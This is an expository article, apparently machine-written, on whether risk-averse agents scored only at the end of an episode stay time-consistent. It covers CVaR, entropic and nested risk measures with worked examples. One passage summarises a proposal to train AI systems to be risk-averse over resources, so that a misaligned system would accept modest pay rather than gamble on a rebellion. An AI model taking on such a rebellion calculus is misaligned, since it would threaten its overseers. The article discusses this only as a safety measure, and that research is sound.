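# Time consistency of risk-averse agents judged on whole trajectories

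## Judging an episode at its end, and what it means to be risk-averse about the verdict

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act over many steps and scoring what it does. Training normally pushes the agent toward the highest average score, but a risk-averse agent gives bad outcomes extra weight and will accept a lower average if that makes disasters rarer or milder. Such an agent plans at the start of a task and learns more as it goes. It is time-consistent, roughly, if its later evaluations agree with its earlier ones. Financial mathematicians developed much of the theory for investors and insurers, but it also applies to AI systems whose work a person grades only at the end.

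### From a finished episode to a score

An episode is one run of a task from start to end. The trajectory is the record of every state the agent met and every action it took during that run. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action, given what has happened so far. Because chance events affect a run (a supplier is late, a website is down), one policy can lead to many trajectories.

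Some tasks are much easier to judge afterwards than along the way. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, give the example of a robot folding a pile of clothes. It is unclear how to score each arm movement, but anyone can judge the pile when the robot stops. Their learner therefore receives one label per episode, good or bad. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, had studied a learner that receives only the sum of an episode's rewards, not the reward for each step. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025), the judge chooses among several grades. In each case, the final score is the single number that represents the verdict.

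Judges often find it easier to compare two pieces of work than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting language models to human preferences, relies on such comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the steps. People see two outputs for the same request and pick the better one. A reward model, usually a second network that gives each output a number, then learns scores that make those choices likely. Researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge prefers the first output with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the first score minus the second. The judge picks the first output about 73% of the time if it leads by one point and about 95% of the time if it leads by three. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so comparisons cannot determine the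 zero point of the scale. Training then adjusts the policy to raise the average learned score, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

According to *RENEW* (2026), RLHF typically compares segments of trajectories. For agents that use tools over many turns, researchers now also score the complete run. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) supplies pairs of better and worse trajectories for training reward models on entire runs. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a weighted Bradley–Terry model to turn pairwise comparisons of coding agents' trajectories into scores. For eight trajectories, the method compares 20 of the 28 possible pairs.

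The usual target is still the mean. Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024) argue in *RA-PbRL* that training on preferences should take the bad tail of outcomes into account, because a language model can have low average harmfulness even when its answers hurt a minority of users.

### One verdict, or a reward at every step

In textbook reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward after each action and tries to maximize the total. Partway through an episode, it can split that total into the reward it has already received and the return-to-go, which is the reward it can still earn. A single verdict at the end may not split this way. For example, someone grading a research assistant's work might forgive a clumsy search because the conclusion is sound, or mark down a sound conclusion because of one rude e-mail sent earlier.

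Zhao and colleagues allow for final scores that can't be split into step rewards, so they let the policy depend on the whole history. History can matter even when quality adds up step by step. In Chatterji and colleagues' model, an S-shaped curve turns total quality into a chance of approval, so how much one more point of quality raises that chance depends on what came before.

The alternative is to label the steps. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) distinguishes outcome supervision, where the learner sees trajectories and their outcomes, from process supervision, where it also learns whether each step was valid. Process supervision takes a lot of work, since an expert or a formal checker has to go through every step. Outcome supervision gets worse as tasks get longer. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a single reward at the end becomes sparser and noisier per step, and spreading it evenly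 over the actions credits or blames steps that didn't affect the result. Besides these difficulties of learning, caution about the verdict creates another that would remain even if the agent knew the odds and exactly how the judge decides.

### Four ways to value an uncertain score

Before the episode starts, the final score is a random quantity, X. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, give the example of a choice between 50 for sure and a 5% chance of 1,000. Both are worth 50 on average, but most people take the sure 50. A risk measure formalizes this caution by reducing a distribution of scores to one number, counting bad outcomes more heavily than an average would.

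*Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control*, a tutorial by Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017), includes a small lottery that we can use to compare the rules. The final score is 10, 5 or 2, each with probability one third, so the mean is 17/3, or about 5.67.

Conditional value-at-risk at level α, CVaR for short, is the average score over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Take α = 1/2. The score of 2 fills a third of the probability, and the missing sixth has to come from the score of 5, so the tail average is (1/3 × 2 + 1/6 × 5) ÷ 1/2 = 3. (Averaging all scores at or below the median would give 3.5. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh warn against this shortcut for lotteries with discrete outcomes.) A formula with a threshold b gives the same answer:

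CVaR_α(X) = sup over b of { b − E[(b − X)+] / α }

If we read b as a target, (b − X)+ is the amount by which the score falls short of it, or zero if it does not. A higher target adds more to the expression, but the expected shortfall, multiplied by 1/α, is subtracted. With b = 2 the expression is 2. With b = 5 the shortfall is 3 with probability 1/3, so the expected shortfall is 1 and the expression is 5 − 2 × 1 = 3. With b = 10 it drops to about 1.33. The best b is 5, where the worst half of the outcomes ends. Finance papers usually state this for losses, with a minimum in place of the maximum and the signs reversed.

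CVaR depends on both how bad the worst case is and how likely it is. In Petrik and Ghavamzadeh's car-insurance example, an uninsured driver has a 7.5% chance of a $2,500 accident and a 0.5% chance of a $10,000 one. If the major accident costs $1 million instead, the 5% quantile stays at −$2,500, while CVaR at the 5% level falls from −$3,250 to −$102,250. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, prove that, in general, an arbitrarily small probability of a sufficiently extreme loss can move CVaR by any amount.

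The entropic risk measure is −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)], where a larger β means more caution. It is the guaranteed score that an agent with exponential utility, 1 − exp(−βx), values as much as the gamble X. Economists call this utility CARA, for constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent's caution does not depend on how much it already has. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use a Taylor expansion to show that for small β the entropic value is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance, which is also a popular criterion.

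| Criterion | Value of the lottery (10, 5 or 2) |
|---|---|
| Mean | 5.67 |
| CVaR, α = 1/2 | 3.00 |
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | 5.15 |
| Mean − (β/2) × variance, β = 0.1 | 5.12 |
| Entropic, β = 1 | 3.05 |
| Mean − (β/2) × variance, β = 1 | 0.22 |

In the last row, mean minus variance values the lottery at 0.22 even though it never pays less than 2, so an agent using that criterion would give it up for a sure score of 1. The variance penalizes the 10 as well as the 2. In Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's framework, the criterion with β = 1 qualifies only for outcomes that never exceed their mean by more than 1, and the 10 exceeds it by more than 4.

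Adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to all four criteria, so it doesn't matter that comparisons leave the zero point undetermined. However, doubling every score doubles the mean and the CVaR but not the entropic value, so a given β has no definite meaning until the unit of the scores is fixed.

### Evaluating once, evaluating at every step, and time consistency

A static risk measure values the final score once, at the start, from the score's distribution over all the ways the episode could go. A nested risk measure works backwards from the end to the start, at each step replacing the uncertain values of the next step with one risk-adjusted number. Delage (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*, calls static measures easy to interpret; nested measures can be hard to interpret, but they fit the usual step-by-step methods for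 computing a policy. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) points out that the two are different objectives except in the entropic case (which has the plain mean as its limit).

Law invariance means that two prospects with the same distribution of final scores receive the same value. For example, a bet that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails is worth the same as a bet with those payoffs swapped. All four criteria in the table have this property when an agent applies them once to the final score. Nested measures generally lose it because they also depend on when uncertainty is resolved.

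The literature uses "time consistency" in two senses. The first concerns how an agent ranks prospects. If a consistent agent will judge one prospect at least as good as another in every situation that can arise next, it judges that prospect at least as good now. In *Ergodic Risk Measures*, Rojas and Lee (2025) describe this as asking whether new information can change the agent's mind about how risky one thing is relative to another. That description is a little loose, because a consistent agent may prefer A after good news and B after bad news. It may not, however, strictly prefer B beforehand if it knows that it will find A at least as good whatever the news.

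Under the second reading, time consistency means that a policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal at every later stage, given what has happened by then. Shapiro and Li use this definition and note that plans chosen by static CVaR can violate it, and that the standard remedy is the nested formulation.

The readings of time consistency can disagree even for a nested measure. Suppose a coin flip leads either to a score of 1 or to a free choice between 5 and 3, and the agent applies CVaR at level 1/2 at each step. The worst half of the coin flip is the score of 1, so the whole prospect is worth 1 whatever the agent plans to choose on the good branch. A plan to take the 3 is therefore optimal at the start, but once the agent reaches the good branch, it will prefer the 5. No ranking has reversed, because the two plans were tied beforehand. The plan to take the 5 stays optimal throughout,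 but an agent that started with the other optimal plan will abandon it. Shapiro and Li trace such failures to measures that are not strictly monotone, meaning that an improvement in some branch can leave the total value unchanged. The entropic measure avoids this problem because any improvement with positive probability raises it.

They also prove that, under mild conditions, one can construct later criteria that make a given policy time consistent. This complicates the second reading, because we can't say whether a plan stays optimal until we specify how the agent will evaluate its options midway.

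### Averse to what?

Calling an agent risk-averse leaves open which uncertain quantity it is cautious about, and there are at least three candidates.

One source of risk is chance in the world. The same policy can produce a good trajectory in one episode and a bad one in another, and a risk-averse agent tries to avoid the bad ones.

The judge may also be unpredictable, giving different verdicts on the same trajectory. In Chatterji and colleagues' setting, the label is random even when the trajectory is fixed. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes a random-utility model in which the judge perceives each option's true reward plus a noise term. One choice of noise distribution gives the Bradley–Terry model.

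Whether the risk measure is applied before or after this noise is averaged out can change how it ranks policies. Suppose one policy always produces the same mediocre trajectory, which the judge approves half the time, and another picks with equal probability between a trajectory the judge always approves and one the judge always rejects. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the raw verdicts have the same distribution under both policies, so any law-invariant risk measure gives them the same value. CVaR at level 1/2, for example, is 0 for each. Now suppose the final score is instead the trajectory's chance of approval, which is roughly what a fitted model would supply. The first policy always scores 0.5, so its CVaR is 0.5, while the second still scores 1 or 0 with equal probability and has a CVaR of 0. An agent trained on fitted scores is therefore cautious about which trajectory occurs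 but not about noise in the judge's verdict, whereas an agent trained on raw verdicts is cautious about both, and a single unusually harsh grade could substantially lower its CVaR.

The third candidate is variation in the resources the agent owns. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to prefer, for example, $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing, so that a misaligned system would rather accept modest pay than gamble on a rebellion. It recommends exponential utility over wealth. With its illustrative coefficient of 0.01 per dollar, the gamble is worth about $38 to the agent, slightly less than the sure $40. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) have trained language models toward this disposition in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. The formula is again the entropic one, but applied to money or computing power instead of a judge's verdict.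 An agent with this disposition could still risk a whole episode's grade on an unlikely success if nothing it owned depended on the grade.

Plans are tested mainly by chance in the world, because it resolves gradually while the agent still has choices to make, whereas the judge's noise arrives after the last action. Suppose an agent wants to avoid a bad final score and starts with the plan that is best at the outset. Will it still want to follow that plan halfway through, when some of the chance events have been resolved? And since the agent is indifferent between two trajectories with the same final score, what does judging by that score fail to protect against?

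## How caution about the final score makes an agent change its plan

An agent that applies CVaR to the final score can choose the best plan at the start and still want to abandon it halfway through, even if all the probabilities it assumed were correct. This can happen in a problem with only one coin flip and one choice.

### A plan that looks best only from the start

The two-branch example could describe an agent that compiles a report from an online database, which is equally likely to be up or down. If the database is up, the report earns a final score of 10. If it is down, the agent can hand in a short report, which earns 4, or try to reconstruct the missing data, which has an even chance of working and earning 9 or failing and earning 1.

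Suppose the agent uses CVaR at α = 0.5, the average over the worst half of outcomes. If it plans to gamble, the final score is 10 with probability 1/2, 9 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4. The worst half consists of the 9 and the 1, so the plan is worth 5. If it plans to take the sure option, the worst half is all 4s, so the plan is worth 4. The agent therefore starts out planning to gamble.

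Then the database turns out to be down, and the agent applies the same criterion to its remaining options. The worst half of the gamble is now the score of 1, so the gamble is worth 1. The sure option is still worth 4, so the agent hands in the short report.

This breaks time consistency under both readings. The two plans tie on the good branch and the agent prefers the sure option on the bad branch, so it should not have preferred the gamble beforehand. The plan that was optimal at the start is also no longer optimal.

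The switch also makes the results worse by the agent's original standard. Over 1,000 episodes, an agent that sticks to the plan scores 10 about 500 times, 9 about 250 times and 1 about 250 times. Its worst 500 episodes average 5, and all 1,000 average 7.5. An agent that switches scores 10 about 500 times and 4 about 500 times, so its worst 500 episodes average 4 and all 1,000 average 7. It never scores below 4, but a developer who chose CVaR at level 0.5 had already accepted some scores of 1 in exchange for the 9s.

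### How bad news uses up the tail

CVaR defines the bad tail as a fixed share of all episodes. Here that share is half, and the bad branch fills it completely. Before the flip, the agent therefore counts every outcome on the bad branch and ranks its options there by their plain averages, 5 against 4. An agent that applies level 0.5 again after the flip considers only the worst half of the bad branch, which is the worst quarter of all episodes. It has become more cautious, although its level is unchanged.

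Pflug and Pichler (2015), in *Time Consistent Decisions and Temporal Decomposition of Coherent Risk Functionals*, proved a theorem that says how the level has to change. In the form that Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, use for scores, it reads:

CVaR_α(X) = min over w of Σ_s p(s) · w(s) · CVaR_{α·w(s)}(X | s)

The sum runs over the states s that the agent may reach next, each with probability p(s). The weights w(s) lie between 0 and 1/α, and their p(s)-weighted average is 1. At the minimum, α·w(s) is the fraction of outcomes in state s that belongs to the overall bad tail. A state that contributes more than its proportional share to the tail has a weight above 1, and an agent that reaches it should use a higher, less cautious level.

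For the plan to gamble, the minimum is reached with a weight of 2 on the bad branch and 0 on the good branch. The level on the bad branch becomes 0.5 × 2 = 1, so that branch is valued at its ordinary mean, and the formula gives the correct value, 1/2 × 2 × 5 = 5. Keeping the level at 0.5 on both branches would require weights of 1 and 1, which give 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 1 = 5.5, more than the minimum. Godbout and Durand work through a larger problem with the same feature. At α = 0.5, one of two equally likely branches contains the entire worst half of the outcomes, so its level must rise to 1.

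The right level also depends on events that did not happen. Suppose the good branch paid 2 instead of 10. The worst half under the plan to gamble would then contain the 1 and some of the 2s, for a value of 1.5, while the plan to take the sure 4 would be worth 2. The agent should now plan to take the sure 4, although its choice when the database is down has not changed. More generally, two histories can end in the same state with different shares of the tail. Rigter (2022) therefore notes in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that the best policy for a static risk objective need not be Markovian, meaning that the agent may need to know more than the current state to choose its action.

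So nobody can write down the sequence of levels before studying the particular problem. Pflug and Pichler make the same point about their adjusted criteria, and *Time-inconsistent multistage stochastic programs* (2011) likewise concludes that the risk profile has to vary over time. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) studies trading strategies that offset financial risk. It cites a 2016 result by Godin that, under technical conditions, static CVaR is consistent with a CVaR whose level varies over time. The paper calls the sequence of levels "non-trivial to derive" and instead trains its static agent directly on the final loss. A common alternative, according to *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026), is to add the costs accumulated so far to the state.

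### Reversals that follow any news

In the database example, the agent changes its mind only after bad news. Financial mathematicians had found cases in which an agent changes its mind whatever the news is.

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2007), in *Coherent multiperiod risk adjusted values and Bellman's principle*, consider an investment with six equally likely results. After news they label "up", the results are −10, 12 and 14. After "down", they are −20, 22 and 22. The investor values the investment using CVaR at level 2/3, which is the average of the worst two-thirds of the results, and accepts it if that value is positive. After either piece of news, the worst two results average 1. Before the news, however, the worst four of the six are −20, −10, 12 and 14, which average −1, so the investor turns down an investment that it is certain to find acceptable once the news arrives.

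The changing level also explains this. All three results after "up" belong to the overall tail, so the level there should be 1. After "down", only the −20 does, so the level should be 1/3. An investor who uses 2/3 in both cases is too cautious after "up" and not cautious enough after "down".

Pflug and Pichler give an example with two competing prospects, each with four equally likely results, and show what happens when the levels are adjusted. They state the example in losses, and subtracting each loss from 60 turns it into a score.

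| | Prospect A | Prospect B |
|---|---|---|
| Results after "up" | 8 or 32 | 1 or 49 |
| Results after "down" | 0 or 60 | 1 or 53 |
| CVaR at the start, level 2/3 | 11 | 13 |
| CVaR after "up", level still 2/3 | 14 | 13 |
| CVaR after "down", level still 2/3 | 15 | 14 |
| CVaR after "up", adjusted level 5/6 | 17.6 | 20.2 |
| CVaR after "down", adjusted level 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

With a constant level, the agent prefers B at the start but switches to A after either piece of news, whereas with the adjusted levels it prefers B throughout. The adjustment makes the agent less cautious after "up" and more cautious after "down", because the tail of prospect B contains more of the "up" results.

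The same effect can occur without CVaR. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2012), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, adapt an example from Roorda and co-authors (2005) in which the agent chooses between a gamble and a sure score of 50. The gamble consists of two moves, each up or down. Converted from costs, its score is 100 if the moves match and 0 if they differ. The agent considers two values for the probability of an up move, 0.4 and 0.6, and uses whichever gives the lower average score. Before the first move, the probability of a match is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 under both values, so the gamble is worth 52 and the agent prefers it. After the first move, in either direction, the lower average is 40, so the agent prefers the sure 50. Its preference changes because it must apply one pessimistic assumption to both branches at the start, but can later choose the most pessimistic assumption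 for the branch it is on.

### Is the agent simply learning?

In the database example, the agent's original plan already specified what to do if the database was down, and the agent had valued that instruction using the same even odds of success. When the outage occurs, the agent learns which branch it is on but nothing more about the gamble. Its change of plan therefore differs from that of a sensible person who revises a plan after getting news it didn't cover. An agent that maximizes the mean learns the same thing and keeps its plan to gamble, since gambling has the higher mean both before the outage (7.5 versus 7) and after it (5 versus 4).

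Learning something new would be a different reason to change the plan. If the agent discovered during the outage that reconstruction succeeds only one time in ten, the gamble's average would fall to 1.8, and the agent should then take the 4 even by its original criterion.

Cases like the one from Artzner and colleagues are even harder to explain as learning. The investor changes its decision after both "up" and "down", so it can't be responding to the difference between the two messages. If it already knows it will accept the investment tomorrow whichever message it hears, it has no new fact to wait for.

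The objection is partly right. Pflug and Pichler conclude that a decision maker who receives partial information must change its preferences among the remaining options to stay consistent with the original goal. In the database example, the agent abandons the gamble if it keeps using CVaR at level 0.5 and goes through with it if it switches to the mean.

Abandoning the original plan can also be defended, since someone facing an even chance of a 1 might reasonably ask why episodes in which the database was up should matter now. But a developer who agrees, and wants caution within each bad situation, should not have asked for a high average over the worst half of all episodes. If the developer does want that average, the agent's change of plan only lowers it.

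The inconsistency could also lower the agent's score. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, point out that time-inconsistent agents may need to give something up to stop themselves from going back on a plan. At the start of the database example, an agent that foresaw its change of mind would give up almost one point from every score to guarantee that it gambled, because anything above 4 beats the result it otherwise expects. Once the database was down, it would give up almost three points to be released from the guarantee. If it gave up 0.9 points for the guarantee and then accepted an unexpected offer of release for another 2.9, it would end up with 0.2, less than the worst result of the gamble.

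### Fixed, precommitted and nested CVaR

Gagne and Dayan compare three ways of using CVaR over several steps. In the *fixed* version, the agent recomputes CVaR at each state, applying the same level to the distribution of final outcomes. In the *precommitted* version, it evaluates risk from the start and adjusts the level according to what happens. The *nested* version is a nested risk measure that uses CVaR at the same level at every step.

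Their decision tree uses α = 0.1. At the start, the agent can accept a certain −4 or take a route that yields 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a state B. At B it chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. From the start, reaching B is exactly the worst tenth of outcomes, so planning to gamble there gives a CVaR of 0.7, against 0 for the sure option. At B, the fixed agent applies α = 0.1 again, compares −2 for the gamble with 0, and abandons its plan to take the sure 0. The precommitted agent raises α from 0.1 to 1.0 at B and gambles. The nested agent plans from the start to take the sure 0, and does so.

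The nested agent is consistent, but it can be extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan extend the tree so that either action at B has a one-in-a-thousand chance of eventually leading to −5. This barely affects the other two agents. But the nested agent considers only the worst tenth of outcomes at every step, so the −5 still determines its choice at the start, and it accepts the certain −4.

A small grid world shows all three behaviours. The agent starts in the top left corner. It receives 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left, and −15 for falling off the bottom. Any move can accidentally push the agent down a row, and moves to the right do so twice as often as moves to the left. At α = 0.18, the precommitted agent heads right from every position, even the bottom row. The fixed agent also starts by heading right but turns back if it slips to a lower row. The nested agent quits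 immediately. At lower and higher values of α, the three behave more alike.

The precommitted agent keeps going from the bottom row, even though it would head left if it began an episode there with its original α. Its bad luck has placed it in the tail, which raises α. Gagne and Dayan remark that this updating justifies a form of the gambler's fallacy, since earlier luck changes how much risk the agent should take next.

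Gagne and Dayan also looked for risk aversion in people, using existing data from the two-step task, a standard psychology experiment. On each of 200 trials, a participant chooses between two options, each of which leads to one of two second-stage states with probabilities of 70% and 30%. The participant then chooses again and either wins or doesn't, and the chances of winning drift over time. Gagne and Dayan fitted two models to the choices of the 792 participants who had responded on every trial, one based on the mean and the other on CVaR with a separate α for each participant.

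The CVaR model fitted slightly better on average than the mean-based model after a penalty for its extra parameters, although it was the better model for only 40.2% of participants. Many of those participants had an estimated α below 0.2, which is substantial caution for such low stakes. In the mean-based model, their caution had partly appeared as slow learning or a habit of repeating choices. Because the alternative is more uncertain, a cautious person may stay with a familiar option that has started to fail. In a simulation, an agent with α = 1 abandoned a failing option on trial 10, and one with α = 0.1 did so on trial 13.

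These data are evidence that some people are risk-averse in a two-step task, but they can't show whether people reverse their plans. The task is too simple for that, and all three versions of CVaR gave equivalent results on it. The fitted α also combines dislike of chance with dislike of not knowing the odds. Gagne and Dayan propose the grid world as a basis for experiments that could distinguish the versions.

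### Other criteria, and when the plan survives

Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015) say in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* that similar paradoxes can arise with other risk measures. We can check this by applying several criteria to the database example.

| Criterion | Gamble, at start | Sure 4, at start | Gamble, on bad branch | Sure 4, on bad branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.5 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
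| Worst case | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Mean − 0.08 × variance | 6.36 | 6.28 | 3.72 | 4 |
| 80% mean + 20% worst case | 6.2 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 4 |

An agent that uses mean minus variance reverses its plan in the same direction as one that uses CVaR, but for a different reason. The variance at the start comes from the spread within the bad branch and the gap between the branch averages. Gambling adds spread within the bad branch, but it also raises that branch's average from 4 to 5, closer to the other branch's 10. The narrower gap reduces the variance by 2.75. Once the agent is on the bad branch, the other branch no longer counts, so the gamble loses that advantage.

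The last row reverses in the opposite direction. The agent plans to take the safe option but prefers to gamble once the database is down. At the start, the gamble's higher mean counts for only half as much, because the bad branch occurs half the time, but its lower worst case counts in full. Pflug and Pichler show with a different example that every mixture of the mean and the worst case can reverse, though neither does alone. A developer who inspected only such an agent's initial plan could therefore underestimate the risks it will take.

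Even under a criterion that can produce reversals, many problems produce none. In the database example, a CVaR agent changes its plan only if α lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Below 0.4 it intends to take the sure 4 from the start, and above 0.8 it still wants to gamble on the bad branch. A mean-minus-variance agent changes its plan only if its coefficient lies between about 0.063 and 0.095. An agent with no choices left after the news can't change its plan, though its valuation may still flip.

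At the two extremes of CVaR, the problem disappears for every set of outcomes. Gagne and Dayan note that all three versions reduce to the mean at α = 1 and to the worst case as α approaches 0, and both are time-consistent. An agent that judges plans by their worst case can still drop a plan that tied with others at the start, as can happen with nested CVaR; *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) gives an example.

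Pflug and Pichler conclude that an agent can be expected to decide consistently only if it uses the mean or the worst case, nests its risk measure step by step, or adapts its criterion to new information. Their analysis covers coherent risk measures, which include CVaR but not the entropic measure, whose value does not scale in proportion to the scores.

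## Which criteria on the final score never reverse

In the database example, an agent that uses the entropic risk measure keeps to its plan. On the bad branch, the gamble is worth −(1/β) log(½exp(−9β) + ½exp(−β)), which is about 4.22 at β = 0.1 and about 3.55 at β = 0.2. The sure option, handing in the short report, is worth 4 at both values. The agent therefore gambles at β = 0.1 and hands in the short report at β = 0.2, as it planned before the outage.

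| | Gamble, at start | Sure 4, at start | Gamble, on bad branch | Sure 4, on bad branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | 6.70 | 6.56 | 4.22 | 4 |
| Entropic, β = 0.2 | 5.80 | 6.15 | 3.55 | 4 |

At the start, the agent averages exp(−βX) over all outcomes, and the score of 10 on the good branch adds ½exp(−10β) to that average under both plans. This term cancels when the agent compares the plans, leaving the same comparison it will face on the bad branch. At both times, the preferred option therefore changes at β ≈ 0.13. Changing the good branch's score from 10 to 2 would change a CVaR agent's choice of plan, but not an entropic agent's.

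### What law invariance and time consistency leave

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, worked out which other criteria have this property. In their setting, every step brings a new random draw, and the agent must be able to value any bounded final score that depends on those draws. It values each prospect by a certainty equivalent, the sure score that it finds equally good. Their first theorem assumes that this valuation has the following properties:

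- A sure score is worth itself.
- If a prospect improves in some event of positive probability and gets worse nowhere, its value rises (strict monotonicity).
- Small changes to all the scores change the value only a little, and a bet to win or lose a few points becomes unattractive if winning is unlikely enough.
- Prospects with the same distribution of final scores have the same value (law invariance).
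- At every later time there is an evaluation that the agent can substitute for the final score without changing the prospect's value at the start (time consistency). This later evaluation may depend only on what can still happen.

The theorem is that a criterion has all these properties if and only if it has the form

c(X) = u⁻¹(E[u(X)])

for some continuous, strictly increasing function u. In other words, the agent maximizes expected utility and reports the result as a sure score. Its later evaluations use the same u with updated probabilities. The function u is unique apart from its zero point and unit, and it need not be concave, so the theorem also allows agents that like risk. *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures and dynamic performance* (2016) lists these criteria as dynamic certainty equivalents, with the entropic measure as a special case.

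The second theorem also requires that a sure bonus of m points raise the value by exactly m. It replaces strict monotonicity with a weaker condition, relevance, under which a possible loss always counts for something. Only the entropic criteria remain, with the same β at every time. The paper's abstract describes the entropic measure as the only one possible. In the theorem, "entropic" also covers the mean (β = 0), the worst case (β = ∞) and negative values of β, which describe a risk-seeking agent. Only the best case is excluded, because an agent that looks only at its best outcome ignores possible losses.

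CVaR is not strictly monotone, so the first theorem does not apply to it. The second theorem does, since CVaR is law invariant, rises by the same amount as a bonus added to every outcome, and never ignores a loss. CVaR isn't entropic at any level strictly between 0 and 1, so it can't be time-consistent at those levels. The mixture of 80% mean and 20% worst case isn't entropic either, so it can't be time-consistent. Neither theorem covers mean minus variance, because improving one outcome can lower it, but it does reverse in the earlier database example.

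This result is stronger than the finding that a CVaR agent reverses if it applies the same level again, because it also rules out every other later risk measure that depends only on what can still happen. The theorem doesn't cover Pflug and Pichler's adjusted levels, because the right level on the bad branch depends on the outcomes that were possible on the good branch. Kupper and Schachermayer allow for such exceptions when they write, citing work by the economist Mark Machina, that preferences outside expected utility lead to inconsistency at least when the agent does not update them adequately. So an agent could be consistent without maximizing expected utility if it let outcomes that are no longer possible keep influencing its choices, although many people would find that hard to justify.

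For coherent risk measures, which must double when all scores double, the theorem leaves only the mean and the worst case. Shapiro and Li express the same fact in terms of steps, saying that these are the only two static measures one can build by composing law-invariant coherent measures, one for each step. The entropic measure fails the doubling requirement. At β = 0.1, a gamble on 9 or 1 is worth 4.22, more than a sure 4, but a gamble on 18 or 2 is worth only 7.09, less than a sure 8. The agent would therefore gamble on the original scale and take the sure option on the doubled one, although it is time-consistent on either scale.

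### Weaker requirements

A less demanding notion of consistency might allow more criteria. Kupper and Schachermayer mention a result by Weber on law-invariant convex risk measures, which uses a notion that excludes only two anomalies. One is the anomaly in Artzner and colleagues' example, where an investor rejects something that it is certain to accept tomorrow, and the other is its opposite. This leaves the shortfall risk measures. In terms of scores, the value of a prospect under such a measure is the largest amount that one could subtract from every score while keeping expected utility at or above a fixed level.

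An agent that decides consistently whether a single prospect is good enough may still choose inconsistently between two prospects. Suppose the agent values a prospect at the level where the average gain above it equals twice the average shortfall below it. If the agent would value a prospect at or above a given level after every possible piece of news, it also does so beforehand, so it never turns down something it is sure to accept later. But in the database example, it values the plan to gamble at 6.2 and the plan to take the sure option at 6. Once the database is down, it values the gamble at about 3.67 and the sure option at 4, so it switches to the sure option.

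Bensaid, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures*, study the problem in continuous time, where news arrives gradually along a Brownian path. They prove that a shortfall measure is time-consistent only if its loss function is linear or exponential. More generally, if a sure bonus must change the measure by exactly the size of the bonus, the measure must again be entropic, under regularity conditions. Without that requirement, the measures in their framework are certainty equivalents whose utility function can change with the date in a way fixed in advance.

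Additivity over independent tasks is also too weak to rule out reversals. An entropic agent values two independent tasks together at the sum of their separate values, so it can plan each one separately. Kupper and Schachermayer derive this property from time consistency, but the mixture of mean and worst case has it too and still reverses.

### Why two stages are enough

Kupper and Schachermayer's original proof uses a random walk whose upward and downward steps are chosen so that the agent is indifferent to taking each one. For any prospect, the walk can be stopped so that its final position has nearly the same distribution as that prospect. The walk's starting point must then be nearly the prospect's value. This construction needs an unlimited number of steps, which could suggest that the result matters only for endless tasks.

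*Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) proves the entropic theorem with only two stages, so the theorem applies even if the agent re-evaluates only once, in the middle of a task. Föllmer proved a similar one-step result in 2014, under additional assumptions such as convexity. Beiglböck and colleagues still assume that each stage brings a continuous random draw, so that the agent can face every possible prospect. A CVaR agent may never reverse in a particular task with few options.

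The argument begins with a gamble that the second stage resolves and that has nothing to do with the news from the first. The agent must value it equally after any news. Suppose instead that it valued the gamble at 5 after "up" and at 3 after "down", with both equally likely. Compare two prospects:

- Play the gamble after "up" and receive a sure 4 after "down".
- Receive a sure 4 after "up" and play the gamble after "down".

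Both prospects give the gamble half the time and 4 half the time, so under law invariance they have the same value at the start. But time consistency lets us replace the gamble with its later value. One prospect then becomes an even chance of 5 or 4, and the other an even chance of 4 or 3. An agent that prefers more to less cannot value these equally.

When one lottery leads to another, the agent can therefore replace the inner lottery with its certainty equivalent without changing the value of the whole. This doesn't hold for CVaR in the database example. At level 0.5, the gamble on 9 or 1 is worth 1 by itself. The plan to gamble is worth 5, but replacing the gamble with 1 gives an even chance of 10 or 1, which is worth 1. With the entropic measure at β = 0.1, the gamble's certainty equivalent is 4.22, and an even chance of 10 or 4.22 is worth 6.70, the same as the original plan.

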